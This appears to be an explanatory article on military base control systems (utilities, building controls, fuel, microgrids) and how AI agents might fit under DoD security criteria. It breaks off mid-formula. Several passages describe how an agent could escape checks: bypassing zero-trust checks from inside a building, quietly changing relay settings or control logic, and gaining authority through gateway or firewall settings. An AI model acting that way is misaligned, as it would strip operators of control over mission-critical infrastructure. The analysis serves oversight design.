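# AI Agents and the Power, Water, Fuel and Building Controls of Military Bases

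## What base control systems do and how missions depend on them

Like a small town, a military base has roads, power lines, water mains, sewers, fuel tanks and offices, and often an airfield or a harbor as well. Electronic control systems run much of the equipment that keeps these working. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which now also uses the name Department of War, calls them facility-related control systems (FRCS). They start generators when the outside power fails, maintain water pressure, cool server rooms and lock doors. Missions depend on these systems even though they aren't weapons, because an operations center or a hangar full of aircraft is of little use without power, cooling or fuel.

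Engineers could hand some of this work to an AI agent, an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. How much good or harm the agent could do depends on how the control systems are built, who runs them and which missions rely on them.

### From a sensor to an operator's screen

The main design document for these systems is DoD's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (2023). Engineers know it as UFC 4-010-06, after the Unified Facilities Criteria, the building rules that the armed services share. The US Army Corps of Engineers still cites the October 2023 edition in its bulletin for designers, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Design and Construction of Control Systems* (2026). DoD defines a control system as a combination of controllers, sensors and actuators, usually networked, that act together on mechanical or electrical equipment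 to achieve an objective. The definition includes systems that only monitor equipment.

An air handler, essentially a large fan, cools a server room by blowing air across a coil of chilled water. A thermistor, a sensor whose electrical resistance changes with temperature, sits in the air stream. A controller, a small special-purpose computer near the fan, converts that resistance into a temperature reading and compares it with the set point, the temperature it is set to maintain. If the set point is 22°C and the reading is 24°C, the controller sends more current to an actuator, a small motor that opens the chilled-water valve in proportion to the current. More cold water flows and the air cools. When the next reading comes in lower, the controller begins to close the valve. This loop repeats all day without human involvement.

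An operator elsewhere on the base sees the temperature on a screen and from there can change the set point, put the fan on a schedule or respond to an alarm. The servers and screens used to do this for many buildings at once make up the front end.

DoD considers it good design practice to keep most processing local, so that a controller relies on its own sensors and actuators and as little as possible on network data. If the link to the front end fails, the operator can no longer monitor the room, but the controller can still keep it cool. A controller that has received a bad set point may also keep holding it after the link goes down.

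### The kinds of system on a base

The Department of the Air Force's policy memorandum *Civil Engineer Control Systems Cybersecurity* (August 2026) lists the systems that base engineers may own. The table below follows that list, with some regrouping, and adds fuel. The consequences in the table are illustrations, not recorded incidents.

| Kind | What it runs | What a failure could do to a mission |
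|---|---|---|
| Utility | Power generation and distribution, water, wastewater, natural gas, steam | A pumping station stops and a data center's cooling towers run short of water |
| Building | Heating, ventilation, air conditioning, lighting, energy meters | Servers in a command building overheat and shut down |
| Fire and life safety | Fire detection, alarms, suppression | A faulty panel fails to send water to the sprinkler pipes during a fire in a communications center |
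| Airfield | Runway lighting, aircraft arresting gear, ice detection | Aircraft cannot land at night and divert elsewhere |
| Electronic security | Door access, cameras, intrusion detection | Doors stay locked against the crew that needs to get in |
| Fuel | Tank gauges, valves and pumps | Aircraft sit on the ramp because the fuel pumps will not start |

The Air Force list omits fuel and other systems. The memorandum covers control systems that civil engineers own and leaves out those that belong to depots, medical units, nuclear organizations and force protection, as well as those inside weapons. It also notes that security forces own most of the intrusion detection and camera systems. Even a complete civil engineering inventory would therefore miss some of the equipment that a mission needs.

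### The five levels, of which there are six

DoD describes all these systems with the same scheme, the "5-Level Control System Architecture". Despite its name, it has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The scheme separates the parts that resemble office computing and can use ordinary security tools from the parts where those tools don't work.

Level 0 consists of equipment with no network connection. In the server room, this includes the thermistor and the valve motor, which exchange simple electrical signals with the controller. Nobody can attack a Level 0 device over a network, although a valve stuck open can still cause damage. A device's level does not depend on its complexity. A packaged diesel generator with dozens of sensors and several controllers can count as a single Level 0 device if it has no network interface to anything else, while a temperature sensor with a network connection is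 at a higher level.

Levels 1 and 2 hold the networked controllers, which contain the control logic. The two levels differ more in wiring and protocols than in function. Level 1 controllers communicate over specialized control networks, and Level 2 controllers use the Internet Protocol (IP), as office computers do. Controllers at both levels tend to have little memory or processing power, and many have no way for a user to log in. A building that is old or needs high reliability may also have its own operator computer at Level 2.

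Level 3 is the junction between a building's network and the base-wide network. The junction is nearly always an Ethernet switch or a router, and a large system has hundreds of these junctions.

The front end sits at Level 4 with the base-wide network. Operators use the front end to watch equipment, set schedules and handle alarms. Its software can also optimize across many buildings, analyze data in real time and send what DoD calls "supervisory commands" to the controllers at Levels 1 and 2. That capability predates AI agents. Level 4 usually also includes the engineering tools that technicians use to create and modify the control system.

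Level 5 connects the control system to outside networks, for example to e-mail an alarm or upload meter readings to a central server. Some systems have no Level 5, and DoD generally holds that a system that can work in complete isolation should do so.

Real installations fit the scheme loosely. For example, a base-wide fire alarm system often has no base-wide IP network. Each building has its own network, and a relay panel passes its alarms to a radio that sends them to the fire station. DoD offers the levels as a common vocabulary and does not expect every system to use all of them.

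### From a mission down to a fuel tank

Suppose a command building houses analysts who process live battlefield intelligence. The analysts need servers, and the servers need cold air. The air handler that supplies it needs chilled water from a chiller and pumps, which run on electricity. When the public grid fails, the electricity comes from a diesel generator. In many installations, the generator draws fuel from a small tank beside the engine, which a transfer pump refills from a larger tank. That pump needs electricity and a sensor that reports the fuel level correctly.

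Power, cooling and fuel failures take effect at different speeds. Without batteries, servers stop as soon as the power does. A densely packed server room may overheat within minutes of losing cooling. A fuel problem can stay hidden for a day or more, until the tank runs dry.

DoD notes that a critical intelligence mission may not depend at all on the lighting controls in its data center. Its criteria therefore rate a control system by the effect of losing it. A system cannot be rated higher than the mission it serves, and it is rated equally high only if losing it necessarily means losing the mission. A standalone cooling unit with its own thermostat, or a manual control that staff on site know how to use, can lower the rating.

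DoD's process for finding and protecting such links is called mission assurance. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Assurance* (2026) defines it as covering the continued function and resilience of the people, equipment, facilities, networks and supply chains that DoD's essential functions need "in any operating environment or condition". It concerns the assets that support a mission, not how the mission is carried out.

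DoD calls the assets that matter most task critical assets. The detailed rules are in its instruction *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018, revised in 2022). The organization responsible for a mission breaks it down into tasks and then into capabilities, each with a standard for how much is needed, where and when. The military services and agencies that supply those capabilities then identify the assets behind them. An asset qualifies if it has no sound substitute and its loss would damage an essential capability badly enough to severely degrade the mission or make it fail.

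That last condition can hold in four ways, any of which could occur at the command building. The building may have one chiller and no alternative, which makes the chiller a single point of failure. It may need several chillers running together, in which case DoD records the whole group as one task critical asset. (The instruction's example is a set of four locomotives, all of which a cargo operation needs.) It may have a spare generator that already supports another part of the same mission, so that borrowing it would only move the failure. Or it may have a backup that nobody has tested under operational conditions.

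Untested backups deserve the most attention. An asset remains critical until someone certifies that its backup meets the mission's requirements, even if the drawings show a second generator.

DoD then sorts these assets into tiers. Losing a Tier 1 asset would cause a strategic mission to fail, and losing a Tier 2 asset would severely degrade one. Tier 3 covers assets that would move up if DoD assigned them to a strategic mission. The Secretary of Defense also approves a short list of defense critical assets, which rank above the tiers and whose loss could cripple several strategic missions at once. When an incident affects a defense critical asset or a Tier 1 or 2 asset, U.S. Air Force rules require the installation commander to report the "time to impact mission" and an estimated time to restore. For the command building, the time to impact might be minutes if the cooling has failed and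 days if the problem is with a fuel delivery.

Outsiders can't check how well this sorting works, because sharing the list of task critical assets outside DoD requires written approval from a senior official. Public documents therefore describe the method but seldom identify the chillers and generators DoD has applied it to.

### Who owns and runs the systems

On an Air Force base, the base civil engineer, the officer or official in charge of buildings and utilities, is responsible for the control systems. Under the Department of the Air Force memorandum, the base civil engineer sets up a control system program, keeps an inventory and makes sure each installation has a named owner for its systems. The owner is local because the Air Force has no central program office for control systems and no plan to create one. Shop supervisors and technicians usually operate the systems.

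Contractors build much of a base's control system. A controls contractor usually installs the sensors, controllers and building networks during construction or renovation, and the controls vendor typically supplies and configures the front-end software. The base's own IT organization usually provides the base-wide network. DoD usually buys a few building systems with a front end and adds more over the years, rather than an installation-wide system all at once, so operators may use a single screen to monitor equipment of very different ages and makes.

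The services also organize the shared parts differently. As of the 2023 criteria, the Navy required all its control systems to connect to a standard network environment. The Air Force had a dedicated engineering network at most locations, but without a common authorization like the Navy's, and the Army had not formalized an approach. In *Implementing UFC 4-010-06 Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems*, Weinstein (2024) wrote that her Navy facilities office configures the network equipment and servers that connect each new system.

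The military no longer owns some base utilities. US law (section 2688 of title 10) allows a military department to transfer a base's electric, gas, water or sewer system to a utility company or another entity, which operates it and sells the service to the base. The Air Force memorandum covers systems that civil engineers own and people whose contracts bind them to Air Force rules, so whether it applies to a privatized water plant depends largely on the contract. Mission assurance covers more, because a task critical asset can belong to a private company or a foreign government, and DoD has separate procedures for managing the risk in those cases.

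Even without privatization, the people who own a control system may not be the ones harmed when it fails. Maintenance staff may own the cooling controls in a data center, while the tenant whose mission runs on the servers bears the loss. DoD describes that tenant as the "effective" system owner when engineers decide how critical the controls are. This complicates proposals to add an AI agent, because the people who save on energy and labor may not be the people whose mission is at risk.

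### Where an AI agent would fit

An agent with advisory authority recommends actions to people. It needs data but no permission to change anything, so it can read from the front end at Level 4 or work outside the control network on data that Level 5 has sent out. Such an agent might notice that a chiller draws more current each week and suggest an inspection, which a technician then decides whether to do. Its mistakes can affect equipment only if a person acts on them, but they still matter if the technician has stopped checking its recommendations.

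An agent with supervisory authority changes set points and schedules. It would naturally sit at Level 4, beside the optimization software that already sends supervisory commands. The controllers below keep running their own loops, using the set points the agent gives them. The agent doesn't operate the chilled-water valve directly, but it can still overheat the server room by raising the set point to 35°C, unless someone has programmed the controller to reject such a value.

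Direct control means sending commands to equipment, for example to open a breaker, stop a pump or start a generator. The logic for this runs at Levels 1 and 2, so an agent would have to run on a computer close to the controllers or send commands down to them from the front end. The packaged generator at Level 0 is only partly within reach. A networked controller may be able to start it through a simple electrical contact, but no agent can change its internal settings remotely, because the generator itself isn't on a network.

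These boundaries depend on what the agent's account can access, not on its assigned role. The engineering tools at Level 4 are the obvious problem, because an agent with a supervisory role and access to them could change the control logic itself. It would then have nearly direct control of every controller those tools can reach.

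## What the security criteria require and what they would allow an AI agent to do

An AI agent installed in a base's control system has to fit into rules that DoD wrote for human operators and ordinary software. The main set is UFC 4-010-06, the design criteria that define the architecture levels. None of the chapter or section headings in its 2023 edition mentions artificial intelligence, so any conclusion about agents is an inference.

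### Which edition applies

It was unclear in mid-2026 whether the 2023 edition was still in force. The Whole Building Design Guide, the website that publishes DoD's building criteria, still offered it in July 2026 on its page *About the UFC Program*. Another copy on the same website has "CANCELLED" stamped across its pages and lists no successor.

A wider rewrite of the criteria probably explains the stamp. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reported in *Reformed Unified Facilities Criteria (UFC) and Modernized Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG)* (2026) that DoD had cut 25 "core" criteria documents from 2,685 pages to 744. The new versions took effect on 1 July for projects that had not yet reached 35% of their design, and the Corps expected the remaining documents to follow in the summer and fall. The Corps describes the core documents as covering the main engineering disciplines, so the cybersecurity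 criteria may belong to the later batch. The July list may also be out of date, since it still shows older editions of the architecture and structural criteria, which the Corps says were rewritten.

The August 2026 memorandum from the Department of the Air Force treats UFC 4-010-06 as existing policy and requires designers and vendors to follow it. However, the memorandum is weak evidence of which edition applies. It refers readers to Appendix E for the architecture diagram, which is in Appendix C of the 2023 edition, so part of its wording evidently predates 2023.

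The 2023 text is therefore the best guide to the rules, but a designer starting a new project would have to check whether it has been replaced. A replacement could well be shorter, because the reform is meant to drop requirements that go beyond ordinary building practice. The program bars new projects from using archived documents, but a project that cited a document before it was archived can keep using it.

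### Impact ratings

DoD requires every control system to go through its Risk Management Framework. Officials judge how much harm a compromise of the system could cause, choose safeguards to match, test them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework calls these safeguards "security controls", a different sense of "control" from the control of pumps and fans.

The judgment of harm produces an impact rating with three parts. Confidentiality concerns someone reading the system's data, integrity concerns someone altering its data or commands, and availability concerns someone stopping it from working. Each part is Low if the harm would be limited, Moderate if it would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic. Server room cooling might rate Low for confidentiality, because disclosing the temperature would do little harm, and Moderate for the other two.

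DoD lets designers rate a system by comparing it with similar ones, consulting a master list of control system types, using a federal catalog of information types, or following a flowchart that starts with the mission and works down to the equipment. The Air Force starts a control system at Moderate in all three parts of the rating if it meets the legal definition of a national security system, which includes systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military missions. Raising or lowering any part requires a justification and approval.

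A supervisory agent that adjusts forty buildings has a path to the most critical of them, so its rating should probably match that building's. Keeping the agent out of that building would be cheaper than meeting the higher rating.

Confidentiality matters more for an advisory agent than for the equipment it monitors. A single chiller's temperature reveals little, but an agent that has inferred which chillers serve which mission holds something close to a target list. The Air Force refers its engineers to security classification guides for that kind of information, so the agent might need to run on a classified network even though every sensor feeding it is unclassified.

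### Safeguards and authorization

Once designers have a rating, they select security controls, starting from either a general baseline or an "overlay", a set of controls adapted to a class of systems. They then break each control into single testable statements, called control correlation identifiers, and sort these by who is responsible for them. DoD's tables of identifiers fill more than 110 pages.

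For construction contracts, designers edit a 104-page template, *UFGS 25 05 11 Cybersecurity for Facility-Related Control Systems* (2024), which the Whole Building Design Guide also publishes. Several of its provisions suit people better than software. Its contents list includes rules for Moderate systems on account expiration, session lock and session termination. An agent monitoring a chiller plant overnight would keep a session open for hours, so someone would have to decide how those rules apply to it. The template also has separate rules for devices that fully support user accounts and devices that barely support them. The second group matters if an agent controls equipment directly, because those devices may be unable to distinguish its commands from a technician's.

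The authorizing official accepts a system's cyber risk and decides whether it may operate. On an Air Force base, no control system may begin supporting a mission or a building without that approval. The builder can't obtain the approval alone. For example, in its Civil Works program, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) is responsible for designing and testing the safeguards, and the system's owner is responsible for the rest of the process, including the authorization. A company selling an AI agent would presumably be in the same position as the builder.

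A system can be authorized without meeting every requirement. Base engineers must fix the vulnerabilities that cost nothing extra to fix, and for the rest they write a plan of action with milestones. The base commander receives an annual briefing on these plans. The authorizing official may also tailor the security controls to balance security against mission needs. An official who thought the savings or extra reliability worth the risk could therefore permit an agent that a strict reading of the criteria would exclude, and one who thought the risk too great could exclude an agent that a strict reading would permit.

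### Starting generators and protecting set points

Chapter 4 of the 2023 criteria contains the minimum design requirements. Its first aim is to reduce dependence on the network. The clearest example is the backup generator, which should start when equipment nearby measures a loss of power, rather than when a computer elsewhere sends a command. Usually an automatic transfer switch detects that the grid voltage has dropped, signals the engine to start and moves the building over to the generator once its output is steady.

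An advisory agent can watch this sequence and report that the engine took longer to start than it did last month. A supervisory agent could schedule test runs. A direct-control agent might have a second way to start the engine, but the local start must work without the agent. The rule protects the base if an agent fails to act, but it gives less protection if an agent acts wrongly, because an agent connected to the generator's controller might still be able to stop a running engine.

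The criteria also call for critical set points not to be adjustable over the network. In a mission's server room, this rules out almost everything a supervisory agent does. An advisory agent could still work as before, because a technician can walk to the controller and enter the value it recommends. A direct-control agent could still affect the room's temperature by switching off a chiller without changing its set point, so a designer following the purpose of the rule would block that command as well.

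Critical set points must be identified before they can be protected, and shared equipment makes this difficult. Suppose one chilled-water plant serves both an office block and a server room whose set point is locked at 22°C. To save energy in the offices, a supervisory agent raises the temperature of the water leaving the plant by several degrees. The server room's controller opens its valve to compensate, but once the valve is fully open, the room starts to warm, even though the agent never changed the protected set point. To prevent this, the designer would have to treat the plant's water temperature as critical too, or give the server room its own chiller.

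### Failing safely and working by hand

DoD's second aim is to manage the failures that happen anyway. Equipment should fail gracefully, in the state that does the least harm. If a spring opens a server room's chilled-water valve when power is lost, the room will be overcooled, which is only a nuisance. A boiler's gas valve should close when power is lost. The same principle would apply if a supervisory agent crashed. The controllers should continue with an acceptable set point of their own, and no equipment should wait for the agent to return.

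Such protections usually respond to a missing signal. A wrong but plausible signal, such as a set point of 27°C, doesn't trigger them, so the controller also needs its own limits.

The criteria next require degraded operation, which generally means manual switches. A pump might have a switch marked "hand", "off" and "automatic". In "hand", the pump runs regardless of what the control system commands, so a technician can restore water while someone else works out what went wrong. This is the strongest protection against direct control, provided the switch acts on the motor's own circuit. If the switch only sends a request to the controller, the controller and any agent commanding it still control the pump.

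The criteria also cover redundancy, including redundancy with independent control systems. Two chillers give a mission little protection if one faulty controller can stop both. A single supervisory agent in charge of both would reintroduce that weakness, because it could misread the weather or the electricity price and make the same mistake on each machine, even if their controllers are separate. An advisory agent poses a milder form of this risk, since one technician could accept the same bad recommendation for both. Keeping the agent from controlling or advising on one of the chillers would preserve their independence.

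### No access from off the base

The criteria also prohibit access to a control system from off the base and contact between the control system and non-military network addresses. These two rules may affect AI agents more than any others, because many AI products run on their vendor's computers and exchange messages with customers over the internet. An agent of that kind could not connect to the control system, whatever it was authorized to do.

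Advisory agents can avoid this problem most easily, because they can work on a military server with data sent out from Level 5 and never log in to the control system. A supervisory or direct-control agent has to send commands back to that system, so it would have to run on a computer on the base. The base could then use only models that developers let customers install on their own hardware, and it would need staff to maintain that hardware. An agent on a military network in another state would satisfy the rule on addresses but would break the rule on off-site access as soon as it sent a command.

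The same restriction applies to the people overseeing an agent. If supervising the agent required access to the control system, a vendor's engineers couldn't do it from a distant operations center, and someone on the base would have to.

Other provisions in the chapter support the same conclusion. Designers should not build ordinary office computing functions into a control system, which conflicts with using agents whose usefulness comes from web search, e-mail and the ability to run code. Designers must protect privileged user interfaces, so a supervisory agent's account should not have access to the engineering tools. They should keep designs simple but also consider a system's overall risk, which leaves some room to argue that an agent's early warnings justify the added complexity.

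### Connecting a critical system to the base-wide front end

Bases often want one screen that shows everything, including the critical systems. Appendix E of the 2023 criteria describes how to link a critical utility or building control system to a less critical front end. It starts from the principle of limiting what the outside system can do, then sets out four kinds of connection. An agent would most likely sit at the front end, so the choice of connection would largely determine its authority over the critical system. The right-hand column below is inference.

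| Connection | How it works | What an agent at the front end could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wired contacts | The two systems share individual electrical signals, such as "generator running", and no network traffic | See the wired signals, and send only those commands for which someone has installed a wire |
| Gateway | A device with a port on each side passes a chosen list of data points between them | Read the listed points, and change any that the installer made writable |
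| Firewall | A filter on a network link allows some traffic and blocks the rest | Anything the permitted traffic allows, which may include commands |
| Data diode | Hardware lets data travel in one direction only | Read data coming out, and send nothing back |

The data diode suits an advisory agent well because the agent can receive live data from the critical system but can't send anything back, even if the agent malfunctions or an intruder takes it over. The diode therefore rules out supervisory and direct control.

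Wired contacts and gateways allow an agent to have narrow supervisory authority. For example, an engineer could wire a single signal that requests a chiller's energy-saving mode, and the chiller's own controller would check whether conditions permit it. The agent could make only that request and would have no way to expand it.

A firewall can be equally strict, but only if someone writes its rules correctly and keeps them correct. Several common building protocols use the same channel to read a value and to change it, so a firewall that checks only addresses and channels would allow both. The four methods also differ in how an agent could later gain authority without anyone intending it. With wired contacts or a diode, someone would have to pull a new cable or replace the hardware, but with a gateway or firewall, changing a few settings would be enough.

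### The Air Force memorandum

The Department of the Air Force memorandum turns some of these design principles into duties for base civil engineers. If a mission-critical facility, new or existing, depends on the engineers' control systems, they must design or renovate those systems to work in manual override. They must also make sure that more than one person knows the systems. An agent could gradually undermine this second duty if technicians stop practicing the tasks it handles.

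Maintenance contractors face the tightest limits. They must work on site and use government-owned computers. The Air Force prohibits them from connecting their own laptops to the equipment, or the equipment to the cloud, for maintenance. An AI tool that diagnoses faults from a vendor's laptop or a cloud service would break this rule even if it only gave advice. It is less clear whether an agent that runs the equipment day to day is covered, because the rule mentions only maintenance, but the DoD criteria's ban on non-military addresses would block most such agents from connecting that way.

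The memorandum also bars engineers from connecting control systems directly to the military's main unclassified and classified networks. Many are on a separate network for civil engineers, which a system can join only with an authority to connect. The Air Force is stricter about mission-critical systems. These should expose as little as possible to attackers, and engineers should consider keeping them standalone. Engineers should also try to ensure that their systems are "not mission critical to the asset" they serve, for example by adding mechanical backups. A supervisory agent works against these aims because it adds a connection, an account and complex software to a critical system.

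Other provisions would help an agent. New contracts must require open protocols and machine-readable data, so that the Air Force can collect and combine as much data as possible. An advisory agent needs this kind of data. The memorandum partly offsets this benefit by directing engineers not to buy new control systems that use unlicensed radio devices, which include most Wi-Fi and Bluetooth equipment. Cheap wireless sensors are a common way to give analysis software more data, but on an Air Force base the sensors would usually need cables.

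Each of these rules has a tier from 0 to 3 that determines who can waive it. These tiers are unrelated to those for task critical assets. Tier 0 requirements come from above the Air Force and are the hardest to waive, while a local commander can generally waive a Tier 3 requirement. The ban on vendor laptops and cloud maintenance is Tier 0, and the requirement for manual override is Tier 1. The ban on direct connections to the main military networks is Tier 3, though it looks like one of the more important protections against an agent with wide access.

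The whole memorandum is temporary. It replaces one from June 2024 and expires after a year unless a permanent instruction supersedes it sooner.

### Whether a new set point is a configuration change

Under the Air Force memorandum, a design change to an accredited control system needs approval from that system's configuration control board. If the change is relevant to security, officials must also reassess the risk. If every set point adjustment by an agent counted as a design change, supervisory agents would be impractical, because no board could approve a new temperature every few minutes.

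The text doesn't settle the matter. The configuration details that the Air Force requires bases to record, such as installation dates, software versions, locations and patches, describe equipment and software. Operators change set points every day to run a building, and the front end exists partly to let them do so. This suggests that changing a set point within the range the approved design allows is ordinary operation, whoever does it.

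A literal reading of NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalog of security controls, supports the opposite view. It defines configuration settings as adjustable parameters that affect a system's security or functionality, and a set point affects how a cooling system functions. But the catalog also lets each organization determine which types of change need formal control. A base could therefore decide whether set-point changes need it, and would be wise to do so before deploying an agent.

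The first reading seems more workable, but installing the agent or changing what it may do would still have to go before the board. Installation is a design change even if the agent only gives advice. Letting it write set points, widening the range it may use, or connecting it to another building is a security-relevant change. For a direct-control agent, starting a pump would count as operation, while altering the sequence in which pumps start would count as configuration.

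Updates to the AI model are easier to miss because a new version may behave differently under the same permissions and limits, without any change to the control system's own settings. The Air Force's authorization boundary includes information technology that directly supports the operation of the civil engineers' control network, so the computer hosting an agent probably falls inside it. If so, a new model version would need at least an inventory entry, and arguably a new risk assessment. The same would apply to rewritten instructions that tell the agent to put energy savings ahead of comfort.

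The number of set point changes is a problem even if each one is ordinary operation. A human operator might adjust a few set points in a shift, while an agent could adjust hundreds. Together, these changes may amount to a new way of running the base that no board has considered. The board could handle this by approving limits in advance on the range of each set point, how fast the agent may change it and how many buildings the agent may adjust at once.

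### Zero trust

Zero trust requires a system to check each user and device, give each one only the access it needs and keep monitoring what it does. Older network security often treated any user or device already inside the network as legitimate. The Air Force memorandum has a chapter on zero trust, and in November 2025 DoD issued zero trust guidance specifically for operational technology, the computers and devices that act on physical processes. The guidance lists 105 activities, of which 84 form the minimum target.

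Under this approach, an agent would presumably need its own identity rather than an operator's account. Investigators could then tell whether the agent or a person had changed a temperature. An advisory agent would have permission only to read certain data, while a supervisory agent would have permission to write to named set points.

This is harder to apply to direct control, because many controllers have no user login and can't check who is sending a command. The check has to happen at the front end or at the junction between the building and the base network. An agent on a computer inside the building, below that junction, could bypass the check.

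Zero trust also addresses only part of the risk from an agent. It can stop an intruder from posing as the agent and stop the agent from reaching a fuel pump outside its permissions. But an authorized agent that overheats the server room by mistake is using its own identity and permissions, so it would pass every check.

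## Keeping a base powered without the grid: requirements, microgrids and exercises

The local-start rule covers starting one generator for one building. Keeping a whole base running for days without the grid also takes a large fuel supply, generators that can cover for one another, and staff who have practiced for an outage. Federal law sets a standard for the result, and DoD has separate criteria for generators that work together.

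### 8.76 hours a year

Congress set the standard in section 2920 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Energy resilience and energy security measures on military installations*, last amended on 18 December 2025. By the end of fiscal year 2030, the Secretary of Defense must ensure that the energy needed for every installation's critical missions is available at least 99.9% of the time in each fiscal year, which allows 8.76 hours of outage a year. For the most critical missions, the Secretary may set the standard as high as 99.9999%, which allows about 32 seconds a year. If a backup generator takes ten seconds to start and take over its building's load, three outages use up nearly all of that time, so such a mission also needs batteries.

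The law defines energy as electricity, natural gas, steam, chilled water and heated water, so a failed chiller plant would seem to count against the standard even if the base still had electricity. The law doesn't cover fuel for aircraft, ships and vehicles, and housing, shops and privately owned facilities don't count as critical missions.

An annual percentage is a weak guide to the outages that matter most. The Department of Defense's *Resilient Installation Microgrid Design* (UFC 3-550-04, 2024) reports that the average utility customer in San Diego lost power for about an hour and 45 minutes a year between 2001 and 2010. A base with that record and no backup would have had power 99.98% of the time, well within the legal requirement. A single week-long outage would lower that year's figure to about 98%. Because the standard applies to each fiscal year separately, a base has to be prepared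 for a year with a long outage.

Department of Defense (DoD) documents give several figures for how long a base must last on its own. Designers of backup power have traditionally aimed for 72 hours. The criteria for engine generators require seven days of fuel storage on site, with some allowance for confirmed deliveries. DoD's 2021 memorandum *Metrics and Standards for Energy Resilience at Military Installations* promotes 14 days for mission loads, and a directive on continuity of operations mentions 30. The Army, Navy and Air Force all use 14 days for microgrids that support mission-critical facilities. DoD measures how long a base can last at peak critical load without refueling, so fuel deliveries during the 14 days don't count.

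The law also directs planners to use several different energy sources, preferably on the base itself, to promote microgrids, and to favor equipment that runs all year over generators used only in emergencies. If the Secretary determines by the end of fiscal year 2027 that DoD will miss the 2030 deadline, Congress must receive a report on the shortfall within 90 days. The deadline comes as rising demand strains the grid itself. The Belfer Center's *The Hidden Security Challenge* (2026) contrasts this strain with earlier decades, when energy demand stayed fairly flat and bases worried mainly about attackers and extreme weather.

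### From blackout to island and back

A microgrid is a bounded part of the base's electrical network with its own generators, controls and operator screens. Breakers connect it to the public grid at one or more points, and opening them separates it from the grid, which is called islanding. Some microgrids link existing generators beside individual buildings. Others use a central plant with a few large engines, which is generally more efficient for large steady loads but depends more on the base's own power lines.

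On an ordinary day the microgrid is on standby. When the grid fails, every building goes dark, unless the base has a "blinkless" design with a source such as a battery already running alongside the grid. Solar panels disconnect as well. The microgrid controller starts a timer. If steady grid power returns before the timer runs out, the controller does nothing, so a brief interruption doesn't set off the whole procedure. Meanwhile, the command building's transfer switch starts that building's own generator.

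Once the time is up, the controller or a human operator opens the breakers to the public grid. The controller then sends a start command to the generators that don't belong to any particular building. This is a black start, because no part of the network is live. The first generator to reach the right voltage and frequency connects and becomes the reference for the others.

Every later generator must synchronize with the first. Alternating current in the United States rises and falls 60 times a second, and a generator that joined at the wrong point in that cycle would send damaging currents through the machines. Each one therefore adjusts its voltage, frequency and phase (its position in the cycle) to match before its breaker closes. The later machines run in "droop" mode, in which a generator's frequency falls slightly as its load grows. Because they all run at the same frequency, they share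 the load without exchanging messages.

Generators at individual buildings can also supply the microgrid. Once the command building's generator is carrying the building's load, the microgrid closes a breaker that lets the generator feed power back through the building's transformer to the wider network. When the transfer switch detects steady voltage on the network side, it returns to its normal position, and the generator then shares the load of all the connected buildings with the microgrid's other generators.

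The controller then reconnects buildings one at a time, in the order set in the base's restoration plan. It stops when adding another building would leave no spare generator. Engineers call this margin N+1. The network has one more generator than the load needs, so any one can fail without a blackout. DoD specifies that the system never takes on load beyond this limit unless a human user commands it.

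From then on, the aim is to make the fuel last. Solar inverters detect the live network and start to contribute, and the controller starts and stops engines as demand changes. In a long outage, it can shed load by opening breakers to less important buildings when fuel, battery charge or projected endurance falls below a threshold. DoD classifies buildings in advance as essential, supported or discretionary. The microgrid supplies essential facilities in every mode, can drop supported ones during a long outage, and may supply discretionary ones if it has spare power. The command building could be essential or supported, since DoD's examples of supported facilities include headquarters and communication centers.

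When the grid returns, the controller waits again to see whether the power is stable. It then matches the island's phase to the grid's, closes the main breaker, gradually adds the remaining buildings and shuts down the engines.

A microgrid needs working controls, so DoD requires a fallback. If the microgrid's communications or electrical system fails, each building must be able to return to the dedicated supply it had before the microgrid. In some designs, the building generators never join the microgrid, and each building's transfer switch keeps its generator in reserve while the microgrid is live.

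The Unified Facilities Criteria entry for *Resilient Installation Microgrid Design* listed the criteria as active in September 2025, but they may have changed since DoD began its 2026 rewrite.

### Milliseconds and minutes

Microgrid control happens at two speeds. Fast controllers on each generator regulate voltage and frequency and keep the generators synchronized. They act within a fraction of a 60-hertz cycle, and a full cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds. The protective relays that open a breaker when a cable short-circuits must also act almost instantly. A slower supervisory controller decides how many generators to run, how to use the batteries and which buildings to disconnect. DoD compares this to a car, in which the driver gives slow commands and the vehicle's systems carry them out much faster.

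An AI agent could plausibly take on part of the slow job. It would be useless at the fast one, because a language model may need several seconds for a single decision, and hundreds of cycles pass in that time. (DoD's criteria do mention "agent-based control", but this refers to generator controllers that choose a leader among themselves, a technique that has nothing to do with AI agents in the sense used here.)

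An agent could still affect the fast layer through the relay settings, which need to be different when the base runs as an island. Relays detect a short circuit by the surge of current, which can be very large when the public grid supplies it. A few diesel engines may not produce enough current to trip a relay set for the grid, so the fault can go undetected and damage the system. An agent with access to the engineering tools could change these settings in a few seconds, and nobody might notice until the next blackout.

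Within the slow layer, the most tempting decision is how many engines to run. Diesel engines waste fuel at low load, so DoD gives an example rule: if every running generator is below 50% of capacity, shut one down, and if every one is above 80%, bring another source into reserve. Suppose three 750-kilowatt generators share a load of 1,050 kilowatts. Each is at 47%, so the controller stops one, and the other two rise to 70%. This saves fuel, but if one of the two then fails, the load is 140% of the remaining generator's capacity. The island loses power unless a battery or very quick load shedding covers the gap until the stopped engine is running again. With all three running, the same failure would have left two generators carrying the load at 70% each.

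A supervisory agent told to save fuel would push toward the smaller reserve margin, and the saving would look good until something failed. The rule that only a human may exceed the N+1 limit gives some protection, provided the agent has its own account rather than using an operator's.

Each base decides how much of the process should run unattended. DoD allows everything from a system that waits for a person's command at each step to one that needs no user, depending on the mission and the staff available. But its design rules fit poorly with an agent that chooses its own actions. The detailed design must list, for every operating state, the exact commands that each device will carry out and the expected result. An agent could satisfy this only if it chose from a short, fixed list of actions. The criteria also require commercial technology under warranty and exclude research and demonstration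 projects from their scope, which would keep an experimental agent out of a standard microgrid.

An agent would also need electricity while the base has none. DoD requires at least two hours of battery backup for the operator screens and battery power for any controls needed in a black start. An agent running in a data center elsewhere on the base might be unavailable until the microgrid restores power there, so the black start must work without it.

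### Two generators out of three

The value of a spare is easy to calculate. Suppose a building needs two generators and has three, and each has a 95% chance of starting. The 95% is only an illustration. The building has power if all three start or if exactly two do. With *p* for the chance that one starts, the probability is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

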